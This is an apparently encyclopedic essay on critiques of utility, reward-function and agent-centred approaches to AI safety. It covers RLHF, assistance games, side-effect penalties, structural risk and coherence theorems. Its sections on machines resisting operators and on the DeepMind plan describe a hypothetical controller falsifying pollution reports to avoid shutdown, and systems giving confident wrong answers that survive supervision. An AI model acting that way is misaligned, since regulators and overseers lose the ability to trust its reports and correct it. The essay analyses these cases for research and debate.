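# Critiques of agent, utility and reward-function approaches to AI safety, and whether they can scale to societal threats

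## What the disputed approaches are and what counts as a societal threat

AI safety research tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Much of its theory treats an AI system as an agent, something that chooses actions to reach a goal, and asks how people can give that agent the right goal. Researchers call a system aligned when it tries to do what its operator or developer wants. Critics say this approach leaves out institutions, meaning the rules, roles and sanctions that govern how people or machines deal with one another, such as courts, markets and regulators. They argue that a society could suffer serious harm even if every AI system were aligned, because competition, large numbers of systems acting at once, or the uses people choose for them can do harm that no single system's goal accounts for.

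### Three ways to write down a goal

Expected utility theory is the oldest. A utility function $U$ gives every possible outcome a number, higher for the outcomes an agent prefers. Since an action rarely leads to one certain outcome, the theory weights each outcome's utility by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ is a possible outcome, and $P(o \mid a)$ is its probability if the agent takes that action. An ideal agent picks the action with the highest total. For example, suppose a factory owner is deciding whether to add a night shift. She puts the chance of selling the extra bottles at 40 per cent, and she gives a utility of 50 to selling them, −20 to being stuck with them and 0 to not adding the shift. The night shift then has an expected utility of 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 20 = 8, which is more than 0, so she should add it.

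In *If We Succeed* (2022), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell traces this idea from Aristotle's remarks on choosing means to an end to the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed in the 1940s that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. One condition is transitivity, which requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

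Reinforcement learning turns the idea into a training method. The system acts step by step, and at each step a reward function returns a number. Training adjusts the system's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, so as to raise the expected value of the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as only about 0.35. A utility function describes what an agent prefers, while a reward function provides a signal that shapes a system during training. Whether the trained system then pursues the reward is a separate, disputed question.

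The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an example of a badly chosen reward before the modern method existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a hypothetical automatic bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the plant can make 25,000 bottles a week, the market takes 10,000, and each bottle costs 20 cents to make and sells for 30. The designer sets the reward at one point per bottle made. At 10,000 bottles a week, the controller scores 10,000 points and the owner earns $1,000. At 25,000 bottles, the controller scores 25,000 points, but the owner spends $5,000 to take in $3,000. Running at full capacity gives the highest score at any discount factor, and after 26 weeks the owner has lost $52,000 and has 390,000 unsold bottles.

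The plant and the controller's learning both worked, but the reward left out sales. If the designer rewarded weekly profit instead, the controller would stop at 10,000 bottles. But profit also leaves things out, such as whatever the plant discharges into the river behind it.

For many tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. If someone tells a chatbot that they are panicking about tomorrow's presentation, for example, nobody can write a formula that scores a blunt reply against a warm one. Developers instead use a reward model, which learns to approximate human judgement and scores replies during training. Paul Christiano and colleagues set out the method for learning agents in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. They could also call the two equal or say that they could not compare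 them, and the researchers dropped the pairs that people could not compare.

To get from choices to scores, the researchers assumed that the choices follow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two options, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

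If two options have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward option has about a 73 per cent chance, rising to 88 per cent for a difference of 2 and 98 per cent for a difference of 4. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all the pairs. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for raters making mistakes at a constant rate, however large the difference in reward.

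The formula uses only the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding the same amount to the scores of every reply to one prompt therefore leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This means that two replies to different prompts are not necessarily equally good if both score 3. The same text cautions that the model does not imply that human values really are a single number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when many people supply the comparisons, fitting one score to all of them amounts to a hidden rule for weighing their preferences against each other.

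Language-model developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes three steps. Developers train a model to follow a user's questions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards replies that score well. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and optimising it too hard makes the result worse, so developers add terms that restrain the optimisation. He mentions length bias among the surprises. If raters slightly favour longer replies, longer replies will score higher and the model will learn to pad. Developers now also reward answers in domains where they can verify them, but this still trains one system to raise a single score, as RLHF does.

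### One human and one machine

The picture of people on one side and a machine with a purpose on the other goes back at least to Wiener's article. Wiener was worried about machines that act too fast for people to step in. He wrote that people who use such a machine must make sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is "the purpose which we really desire". Writers on alignment, including critics, still quote that sentence. The article's closing paragraphs discuss a different relation, between the individual scientist and the slow social process of science, which none of the three formal models represents.

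Russell describes a "standard model" of AI in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He considers this a mistake because nobody can specify human objectives completely and correctly for a machine operating in the real world. He proposes replacing it with the assistance game, which in its simplest form is played by one human and one robot. The human knows the reward function, and the robot must maximise it without knowing what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Under the theory's assumptions, such a robot has no reason to stop the human from switching it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something she would not want.

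Russell lists extensions of the game to several humans and several robots, and acknowledges that it does not settle everything. He asks for a theory of how AI systems fit into society, much as city planning relates to architecture. He also doubts that anyone could enforce good designs on a person determined to use a bad one, given the world's record with malware.

Some critics of the picture also work with it. In *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), Andrus, Dean and colleagues criticized AI safety for presenting social problems as technically tractable and then working on whether an agent's objective matches that of the relevant humans. Lambert, one of the five authors, later wrote the RLHF textbook. *TASRA* (2023), by Russell and Andrew Critch, quotes Russell's earlier proposal to let one human and one machine stand for humanity and all its machines, and rejects it as too coarse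 for safety.

### What makes a threat societal

A societal-level threat is a possible harm to a whole society or to humanity, whether one system causes it or many together. Critch and Russell distinguish harm to individuals from harm to a society, but they count harm to individuals as societal once it is widespread enough. They then sort the risks into six types by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as a unified group, and whether they intended the harm.

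| Type in *TASRA* | What sets it apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Nobody in particular bears the main responsibility for the systems | In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took over $1 trillion off US shares in minutes |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The effect reaches much further than the makers foresaw | Half of all young adults adopt an advice chatbot, and groups of friends leave jobs and colleges together |
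| 3. Worse than expected | The makers intended a large benefit and got a harm | An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them anxious about each other |
| 4. Willful indifference | The makers do not care enough about the harm to change course | A company brushes aside its employees' warnings because the harmful product is profitable |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals turn the technology to harm | Delivery drones carry explosives |
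| 6. State weaponization | States do the same | A government uses AI as a weapon of war |

Only the flash crash actually happened. The other examples are stories and hypotheticals, which are reasonable in a classification meant to show where to look. They are not evidence of how likely each type is.

An older, simpler division appears in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). It observed that analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last link in a chain of causes, the person who misused the tool or the machine that failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure, the incentives and surroundings that put people under pressure to take risks. Their historical example is the European railway network before 1914. The railways worked as intended, but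 their interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on the First World War.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from accidents and misuse by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. A more careful engineer could have greatly reduced the risk of an accident, as could a less malicious user the risk of misuse. Structural risk would stay about the same, much as a steep slope will sooner or later produce an avalanche no matter who sets it off.

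Their main AI example passes this test less clearly than the railways do. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that jerky driving would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Leaving the brake on would have saved her life. The structural view adds that the same pressure would probably have produced another dangerous shortcut elsewhere, which is harder to show from a single crash. The categories overlap in cases like this, and the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

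Roughly, types 2 and 3 are large-scale accidents, types 5 and 6 are misuse, and type 1 is the most purely structural. Type 4 is partly misuse and partly structural, since profit explains the indifference.

### The argument in four steps

Critics put their case in many ways, but most versions contain this argument:

1. Research on utility functions, reward functions and reward models secures properties of single AI systems.
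2. Some societal-level threats do not depend on those properties.
3. So success in this research would not remove those threats.
4. So effort should move from this research to institutions.

Step 1 describes the main line of work fairly but doesn't cover every branch. Assistance games can include more players, and there is a newer literature on collective alignment, meaning whether a group of interacting AI systems as a whole acts as its operators want.

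Whether step 2 is true depends on how broadly "aligned" is defined. Suppose twenty of the bottle factories share one river. Each has a controller that does exactly what its owner wants, and each releases too little waste to matter by itself, but together they kill the fish. Better work on the controllers would not have prevented this, because they were already doing what they were built to do. If "aligned" is defined more widely, so that a controller that helps to kill a river doesn't count, step 2 fails by definition, but none of the three methods provides that wider property. Fitting a reward model to an owner's choices, for example, captures only that owner's choices.

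Step 2 is hard to deny on the narrow meaning, although it holds more for some of the six types than for others. Alignment would remove most of type 3, where the email assistant learns something its makers never wanted. It would remove part of type 5, because a developer can train a system to refuse criminals, but it does nothing about a criminal or a government that trains its own system. It may do very little against type 1. How severe the remaining harms could get is much less certain. People later reversed the damage from the flash crash. *TASRA*'s example of irreversible harm is a story in which automated companies trade among themselves until they no longer need human customers and use up the resources that people live on.

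Step 3 follows from the first two steps as long as it includes the words "by itself". Those words are needed because aligned systems might help people build better institutions, and alignment would then reduce the other threats indirectly.

Step 4 does not follow. The total risk is $S + T$, where $S$ is the part that depends on the properties of single systems and $T$ is the rest. Step 3 establishes that $T$ remains when $S$ falls to zero, but step 4 depends on how much the next million dollars would reduce each part. If $S$ is 8 per cent and $T$ is 2 per cent, and the money would reduce either $S$ by half a percentage point or $T$ by a tenth of a point, alignment is the better buy. If $S$ is 2 per cent and $T$ is 8 per cent, and the reductions stay the same, alignment is still the better buy, even though it cannot address most of the risk.

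To get to step 4, a critic needs two further claims. The first is that institutions now receive so little effort that a little more would achieve more there than in alignment research. The second is that institutions can hold back these particular threats under competitive pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe favour institutional answers but acknowledge that this is difficult. New norms need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring them and the political means to punish whoever crosses them. Between countries, no higher authority can impose any of this.

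### Großmann's three claims

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), by Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, gives a full recent statement of the case. The paper makes three claims, and argues for each later one by granting what it denied in the one before.

He first claims that alignment is not well defined. People's intentions and values differ, conflict and change over time, and widely used AI systems may themselves change the intentions and values they are meant to match. He also argues that alignment can't be judged by results. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to everyone's satisfaction. If Transformers later did great damage, judging by results would mean calling that system misaligned after the fact. Großmann wants the target fixed in advance,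 because otherwise anything that turned out badly could be called "misaligned". His point supports the narrow reading of step 2.

Next he claims that alignment would not be solvable even with a fixed target. Mathematical results show that checking whether a complex system always meets a requirement is intractable in some settings and impossible for sufficiently general programs. Monitoring during use misses some failures, and training optimizes proxies for the target. Some dangerous abilities depend on the same knowledge as useful ones. Rare failures also add up. A system that fails once in a million uses would fail a hundred times a day if it were used a hundred million times daily.

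The paper's title claims more than its text supports. Großmann acknowledges that the mathematical results concern worst cases and that narrow problems may well be solvable under restricted conditions, but he denies that there is a general guarantee for open-ended use. He responds to the objection that imperfect solutions are good enough by arguing that failures accumulate, and that copying and competition can spread them. That is true, but how much it matters depends on how harmful the failures are, since a hundred break-ins a day would do more harm than a hundred rude replies.

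His last claim is that aligning a system is not sufficient, which corresponds to steps 2 and 3. One mechanism is feedback. A police force sends patrols where its software predicts crime, the patrols record more crime there, and the software sends still more patrols. Another mechanism is crossing a threshold. Explanations and code that were each harmless to provide get a small hacking group past the point where it would have given up on an unfamiliar target. AI can also make comments and applications so easy to send that they swamp offices that relied on the effort these used to take. He also cites experiments in which groups of agents behave worse than their individual training would suggest. Großmann sums this up as alignment not composing, meaning that a system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned.

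Großmann is more careful on step 4 than his title suggests. He wants technical alignment to "complement, rather than substitute for" political and institutional measures, and he grants that alignment research has value. He closes by calling for money now to make institutions and societies more resilient, because waiting for a solution to alignment may delay measures that are already needed. This is a good reason to act now but a weaker reason to take resources from alignment research, because he never compares what the same money would achieve if spent on each.

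## The case for making the single AI system safe first

Many alignment researchers agree that aligned systems could still harm a society, but they want to make the single system safe first for four reasons. First, a machine that works against its operators could defeat any institution around it. Second, the problem of making one system safe is precise enough for proofs and experiments. Third, institutional plans depend on machines that follow instructions. Fourth, other people can work on the institutions.

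### What Christiano means by alignment

The narrow meaning of "alignment" comes largely from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018). Paul Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do", which is often called intent alignment. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he described the stereotypical bad case as a machine that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run while humanity wants to flourish.

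Christiano compares an aligned system to a human assistant who is trying his hardest. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. If he buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them, but she prefers oranges, he is mistaken but still aligned. Knowing more would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned. He could even build an unaligned AI system by accident.

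Christiano kept the definition this narrow because a broader one would include problems he thought were much less urgent and probably needed totally different techniques. He later withdrew the remark about urgency because he didn't think a definition should rank research, but he still wanted to discuss the problems separately. Rohin Shah, who now works on safety at Google DeepMind, defended the separation by arguing that a system that tries to help can make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction.

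Christiano himself calls the definition "extremely imprecise". It isn't clear what "trying" means for a machine, and the training objective doesn't settle it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, for example, but people don't generally aim to have as many children as possible. He considers "what H wants" even more problematic. The definition also leaves out whether H wants something good, and whether anyone besides H has a say.

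### Machines that resist their operators

Suppose a government limits how much waste the twenty bottle factories may release into their river, and relies on each factory's controller to report the amount. If one controller is trying to maximise output and has learned that honest reports lead to shutdowns, it may send false figures, and the limit would then protect nobody from that factory's waste. Courts, auditors and regulators depend on information and on someone carrying out their orders. As AI systems take over more of this work, a system that resists its operators could defeat these institutions from inside.

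Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe a similar danger in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such a system might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. They expect supervision to get harder as the gap between the system and its supervisor widens, so their plan uses AI to help supervise.

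This argument assumes that the system can beat every check on it. An inspector who takes her own water sample would catch the false figures. In case training fails to produce an aligned model, the DeepMind plan also calls for developers to limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee they don't trust. These measures can work without alignment as long as the monitors keep up. The argument is therefore strongest for systems far more capable than their supervisors, but Shah and colleagues leave the new risks from superintelligence to future work.

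### Side effects as lost options

Two lines of research show what precision can achieve, and both are attempts to account for effects on others. One uses penalties for side effects. Suppose a robot must carry a box across a room with a vase in its path. A reward for delivering the box leaves out the vase, and no designer can list everything in the room that the robot should leave alone.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, had the robot earn an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible:

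$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the world, $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the task would take from $s$. The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one, and $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. The researchers gave every possible goal the same probability. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and putting flowers in the vase would take five steps, that task has a value of about 0.59, which falls to 0 if the robot breaks the vase.

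This creates a new problem, because the robot has a reason to stop people from using things up. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. Eating it would make any future task involving the dish impossible, so the robot takes the dish off the belt.

To prevent this, the researchers compared the robot with an imaginary one that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The robot earns the reward for a future task only if the imaginary robot could also complete it. When actions have certain outcomes, the value becomes

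$$V_i(s, s') = \min\big(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of steps the task would take the robot and $n'$ the number it would take the imaginary one. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the value is 0 whatever the robot does, so it gains nothing by taking the dish. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in such a world no policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline does.

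The comparison also has to start at the right time. Suppose the robot opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. If the comparison starts after the door is open, the vase breaks even if the robot does nothing, so the robot has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues start the comparison at the beginning of the task, when the door is still shut.

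Experiments in small grid worlds compared the average number of unwanted acts per attempt with the method, with no extra reward, and with a reward for being able to return to the starting state.

| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Boxes stuck, two-box puzzle | Boxes stuck, three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
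| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding a return to the start fails in the box tests because the robot can't finish the task without doing something irreversible. It loses the extra reward whichever route it takes, so it takes the shortest one and pushes the box into a corner. The exact version of the new method with a baseline avoided every unwanted action, but it ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The approximate version, which uses a neural network, still left about one box stuck on that puzzle, which is a clear improvement on three, though the test worlds are tiny.

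The baseline causes problems when many systems act at once. Suppose all twenty factories on the river are releasing waste, and the fish die if ten or more do. If one factory's controller had done nothing, the other nineteen would still have killed the fish, so any future task that needs live fish has a value of 0 for that controller whatever it does. The same is true of the other nineteen, so the baseline that keeps a robot from taking a stranger's sushi gives none of them a reason to stop. A controller loses reward for killing the fish only when exactly nine others are releasing waste.

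Someone could change the baseline to one in which all twenty factories do nothing, but no owner has the authority to choose a baseline for the other nineteen. Krakovna and colleagues assume that the designer already has a suitable baseline.

### Assistance games with one person and with several

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016) formally defined the assistance game, Russell's alternative to a machine with a fixed objective. They wanted a robot to respond to learning that a person likes coffee by making her coffee, not by wanting coffee itself.

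In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human's preference is a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the reward for $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so she likes paperclips very slightly more, and the robot begins by treating all values of $\theta$ as equally likely. If she makes what she likes best, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. A robot that assumes she is just making what she likes best concludes that $\theta$ is above 0.5, or 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that expects her to be teaching it infers that she has no strong preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

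Because the human and the robot share the same reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the shared reward also makes the game much easier to solve than most games with two players and hidden information. A planner can treat it as a problem with one decision-maker, and the robot only needs to track the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version of the game in which the players take turns, again with one human and one robot.

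The 2016 paper left groups of people with competing objectives to future work. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell also co-authored, took up that problem. Its robot serves several people and maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the sum. The robot can't match everyone's preferences perfectly, and each person now has a reason to mislead it.

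For example, suppose Ann's $\theta$ is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.2, and the robot asks each of them for their $\theta$. If both are honest, it makes 90 staples, worth 36 to Ann and 72 to Bob. If Ann claims her $\theta$ is 1, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 54 to her and 18 to Bob. If Bob then claims his is 0, it makes 50 of each. That is worth 50 to each of them, or 100 in total, which is less than the 108 they would have had if both had been honest.

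Fickinger and colleagues adapted a 1973 theorem by Allan Gibbard to show how hard this is to avoid. They considered rules that give each person a best strategy whatever the others do. If people care much more about what the robot does after the demonstration than about the demonstration itself, every such rule that leaves nothing to chance either lets one person decide or limits the robot to two possible courses of action.

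They also found a partial remedy. If people demonstrate their preferences by operating the robot themselves and experience the results, they lose something by misleading it. This helps less the more often the robot acts on what it has learned, because the loss from one misleading demonstration shrinks compared with the gain. It would therefore do little to protect a system that serves millions of people after a short period of learning. The game also leaves out anyone whose reward the robot isn't trying to learn, such as people who fish downstream, unless one of the players cares about them.

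These models are precise, as claimed, but they achieve this by assuming a baseline or a single human with a fixed reward. Their precision has also helped critics. Because assistance games are exactly defined, Fickinger and colleagues could prove where they fail.

### Alignment as part of institutional plans

Shah and colleagues argue that technical work on alignment also helps governments. If developers can train a model towards any target, regulators can require it to meet a standard that nobody can write as a formula. For example, a law might forbid chatbots from putting undue pressure on gamblers, but a regulator can't enforce that on a developer who doesn't know how to train for it. Some alignment researchers go further and expect aligned systems to help governments and companies cooperate.

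The argument holds for plans that let people use advanced AI under rules, but not for a ban on building it, which needs no aligned system. It also depends on better control over AI going mostly to people who will use it well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned AGI could cause a catastrophe, but they argue that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of people causing one deliberately. In Christiano's definition, the operator H could be a criminal. Critch goes further and holds that no technical advance is safe in itself.

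Shah and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining misalignment as going against the developer's intent, so they count a user's harmful request as misuse, which the developer tries to block. This approach doesn't address developers who want to cause harm, and it may not stop someone who steals the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though in principle some approaches need not. They recommend more robust systems, controls on what those systems can do and, above all, good governance. This is a reason to work on alignment and institutions together, but not to do alignment first.

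### Dividing the work

Shah and colleagues divide severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and focus on the first two. They leave out mistakes because they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of them, and structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create. They call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want governance to supply the other half.

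This group is unlikely to have overlooked structural risk. Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote about structural risk with Zwetsloot in 2019, and the paper's definition relies on much the same test as that work.

Dividing the work makes sense if someone is doing the other half and the two halves don't depend on each other too much. The second condition is doubtful, because a company racing its competitors could switch off its alignment methods, as Uber's engineers did with the emergency brake. Shah and colleagues recognise this danger and call for broader agreement on standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

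Shah has discussed two stories of AI catastrophe, one told mainly as a failure of coordination and the other as a failure of intent alignment. He thought that fixing either failure would make the stories much less plausible. He guessed that, all else equal, an extra technical researcher would do more good working on intent alignment, but that this difference probably mattered much less than which topic the researcher found more interesting.

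Step 4 of the critics' argument requires a comparison like this, but Shah offered his as a guess and didn't try to measure it. His guess depends partly on his being much more optimistic than Critch that governance will cope without extra research. It also applies only to technical researchers, so a lawyer or a diplomat could accept it and still work on institutions.

### An alignment institute that wants a halt

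The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) helped to found the field of alignment and holds one of the starkest versions of the agent-centred view. It expects artificial superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. Its *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's claim is about what the machine would do, even if its builders had good intentions.

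MIRI proposes an institutional remedy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agreement between governments that would halt dangerous advances in AI. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team's announcement, the agreement would mainly limit the scale of AI training and restrict some AI research. The team continued this work in 2026 and had six new papers accepted at a workshop on technical AI governance.

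The halt would last until AI development could go ahead without the risks of misaligned superintelligence, misuse and geopolitical instability. Alignment would still matter, because governments would need good evidence of it before lifting the halt. But they would have to build the institution first, and they would face the problem that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, enforcement between countries.

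MIRI and the DeepMind group (Shah and colleagues) both take misalignment seriously and want governance, but they disagree about how much time there is to learn. The DeepMind group thinks AI progress will be continuous enough for developers to test their methods and correct them as systems improve. It admits that a sudden jump from current chatbots to a system that could replace all human economic activity would very likely bring a major problem it hadn't foreseen. MIRI doesn't think developers should take that risk with current methods.

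## The objection that utility and reward describe AI systems badly

MIRI's warning about superintelligence and the remedies for side effects both assume a machine that pursues a goal. Some researchers doubt that this describes AI systems well. They argue that the theorem behind expected utility implies very little about how a system will behave, and that training a system with a reward doesn't make reward its goal. Most of these critics work on AI risk, and they tend to want a better account of AI systems rather than a shift of focus to institutions.

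### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, such as a 60 per cent chance of earning $3,000 and a 40 per cent chance of earning nothing. Write $X \succsim Y$ if an agent likes lottery X at least as much as Y, and $X \succ Y$ if it strictly prefers X. The forum essay *There are no coherence theorems* lists the four axioms:

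- Completeness: for any X and Y, either $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$.
- Transitivity: if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every Z and every probability $p$ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1 such that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$.

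An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function on outcomes gives a higher expected utility to the lotteries the agent prefers. For example, if a factory owner's best outcome is $3,000 and her worst is nothing, we can assign these utilities of 1 and 0. The axioms imply that, for some probability of winning, she is indifferent between a certain $1,000 and a gamble that pays either $3,000 or nothing. If that probability is 0.6, then $1,000 has a utility of 0.6.

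The theorem shows that one number per outcome is enough to summarise consistent preferences, but it doesn't show that any real system has them, or which outcomes the system ranks highly. A system can also satisfy the axioms without calculating expected utility.

Writers on AI safety have often made the stronger claim that an advanced AI will maximise expected utility because others could exploit it if it didn't. Philosophers call this kind of exploitation a money pump. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap she likes. She starts with an apple, swaps it for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for the apple. She now has the same apple and three cents less.

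*There are no coherence theorems* argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has nothing to do with exploitation, and that none of the other theorems people cite shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid being exploited. Money-pump arguments need further assumptions, which may be false. Suppose a man can't rank a Fabergé egg against his long-lost wedding album, and still can't when a dollar is added to the egg. If he were indifferent between the two, he would prefer the egg with the dollar. He therefore has a gap in his preferences, which violates the completeness axiom.

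A trader could offer him the album for his egg and dollar, and then the egg alone for the album. If he accepts both offers, he has lost a dollar. But if he knows the offers in advance, he can protect himself by never choosing anything worse than an option he has already turned down. He would then keep the album, which doesn't go against his preferences because he doesn't prefer the egg to it. No utility function represents his preferences, yet nobody can pump him for money. An advanced AI could follow the same rule, though this doesn't show that training would produce such an AI.

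### Why any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 Rohin Shah made an objection that applies even if a system satisfies all the axioms. Let a history $h$ be a full record of what a system observes and does, and let $\pi$ be its policy. Now define a utility function on histories:

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would choose} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

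A system that follows $\pi$ always produces a history worth 1, whatever else happens. No history is worth more than 1, so no other policy can have a higher expected utility. The system therefore maximises $U_\pi$, however pointless its behaviour is.

Suppose a faulty controller in a bottle factory opens a valve every seven minutes and does nothing else. It maximises the function that gives 1 to histories in which the valve opens on schedule. A controller that shuts down when its owner tells it to shut down maximises a function of this kind too, as does one that locks the owner out. Someone who knows only that a controller maximises some utility function can't predict which of these things it will do unless they restrict the functions it might be maximising.

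Shah thought people would probably build goal-directed AI, but that this depended on facts about people and their methods, which the theorem leaves out. Grace (2021) explains in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* how the objection bears on AI risk. Some behaviour is harmless, so a notion of goal-directedness that fits all behaviour can't imply that AI is dangerous.

### Outcomes, resources and training

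One reply is to let utility depend only on outcomes and resources. Suppose two controllers each sell 10,000 bottles, but one uses 5 megawatt-hours of electricity and the other uses 8 because it keeps stopping and restarting the line. If utility depends only on sales and electricity, and using less electricity is better when sales are equal, the wasteful controller always ranks lower. We can then predict that a controller maximising such a utility function won't use 8 megawatt-hours when it could sell as many bottles with 5. If utility also rises with sales, the controller has a reason to avoid being switched off.

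The axioms don't imply this restriction, so it needs a separate justification. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that he misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. Grace argued that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directedness, because a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to fix them.

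A year later, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), she was less sure where fixing inconsistent preferences would lead. Her example is a system that prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal to oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. To fix its inconsistent ranking of oranges, it lowers them to the level of pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so its preferences are as inconsistent as before.

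The way AI systems are trained is a better reason for the restriction. Developers train models on long tasks, such as repairing a program, and reward them if the finished work passes a test. This makes the models less likely to waste steps and more likely to do things that lead to a passing result, such as trying another method when one fails. Such training would remove a controller's tendency to open a valve every seven minutes unless it helped with the task. Customers also want systems that can work towards an objective without asking what to do next.

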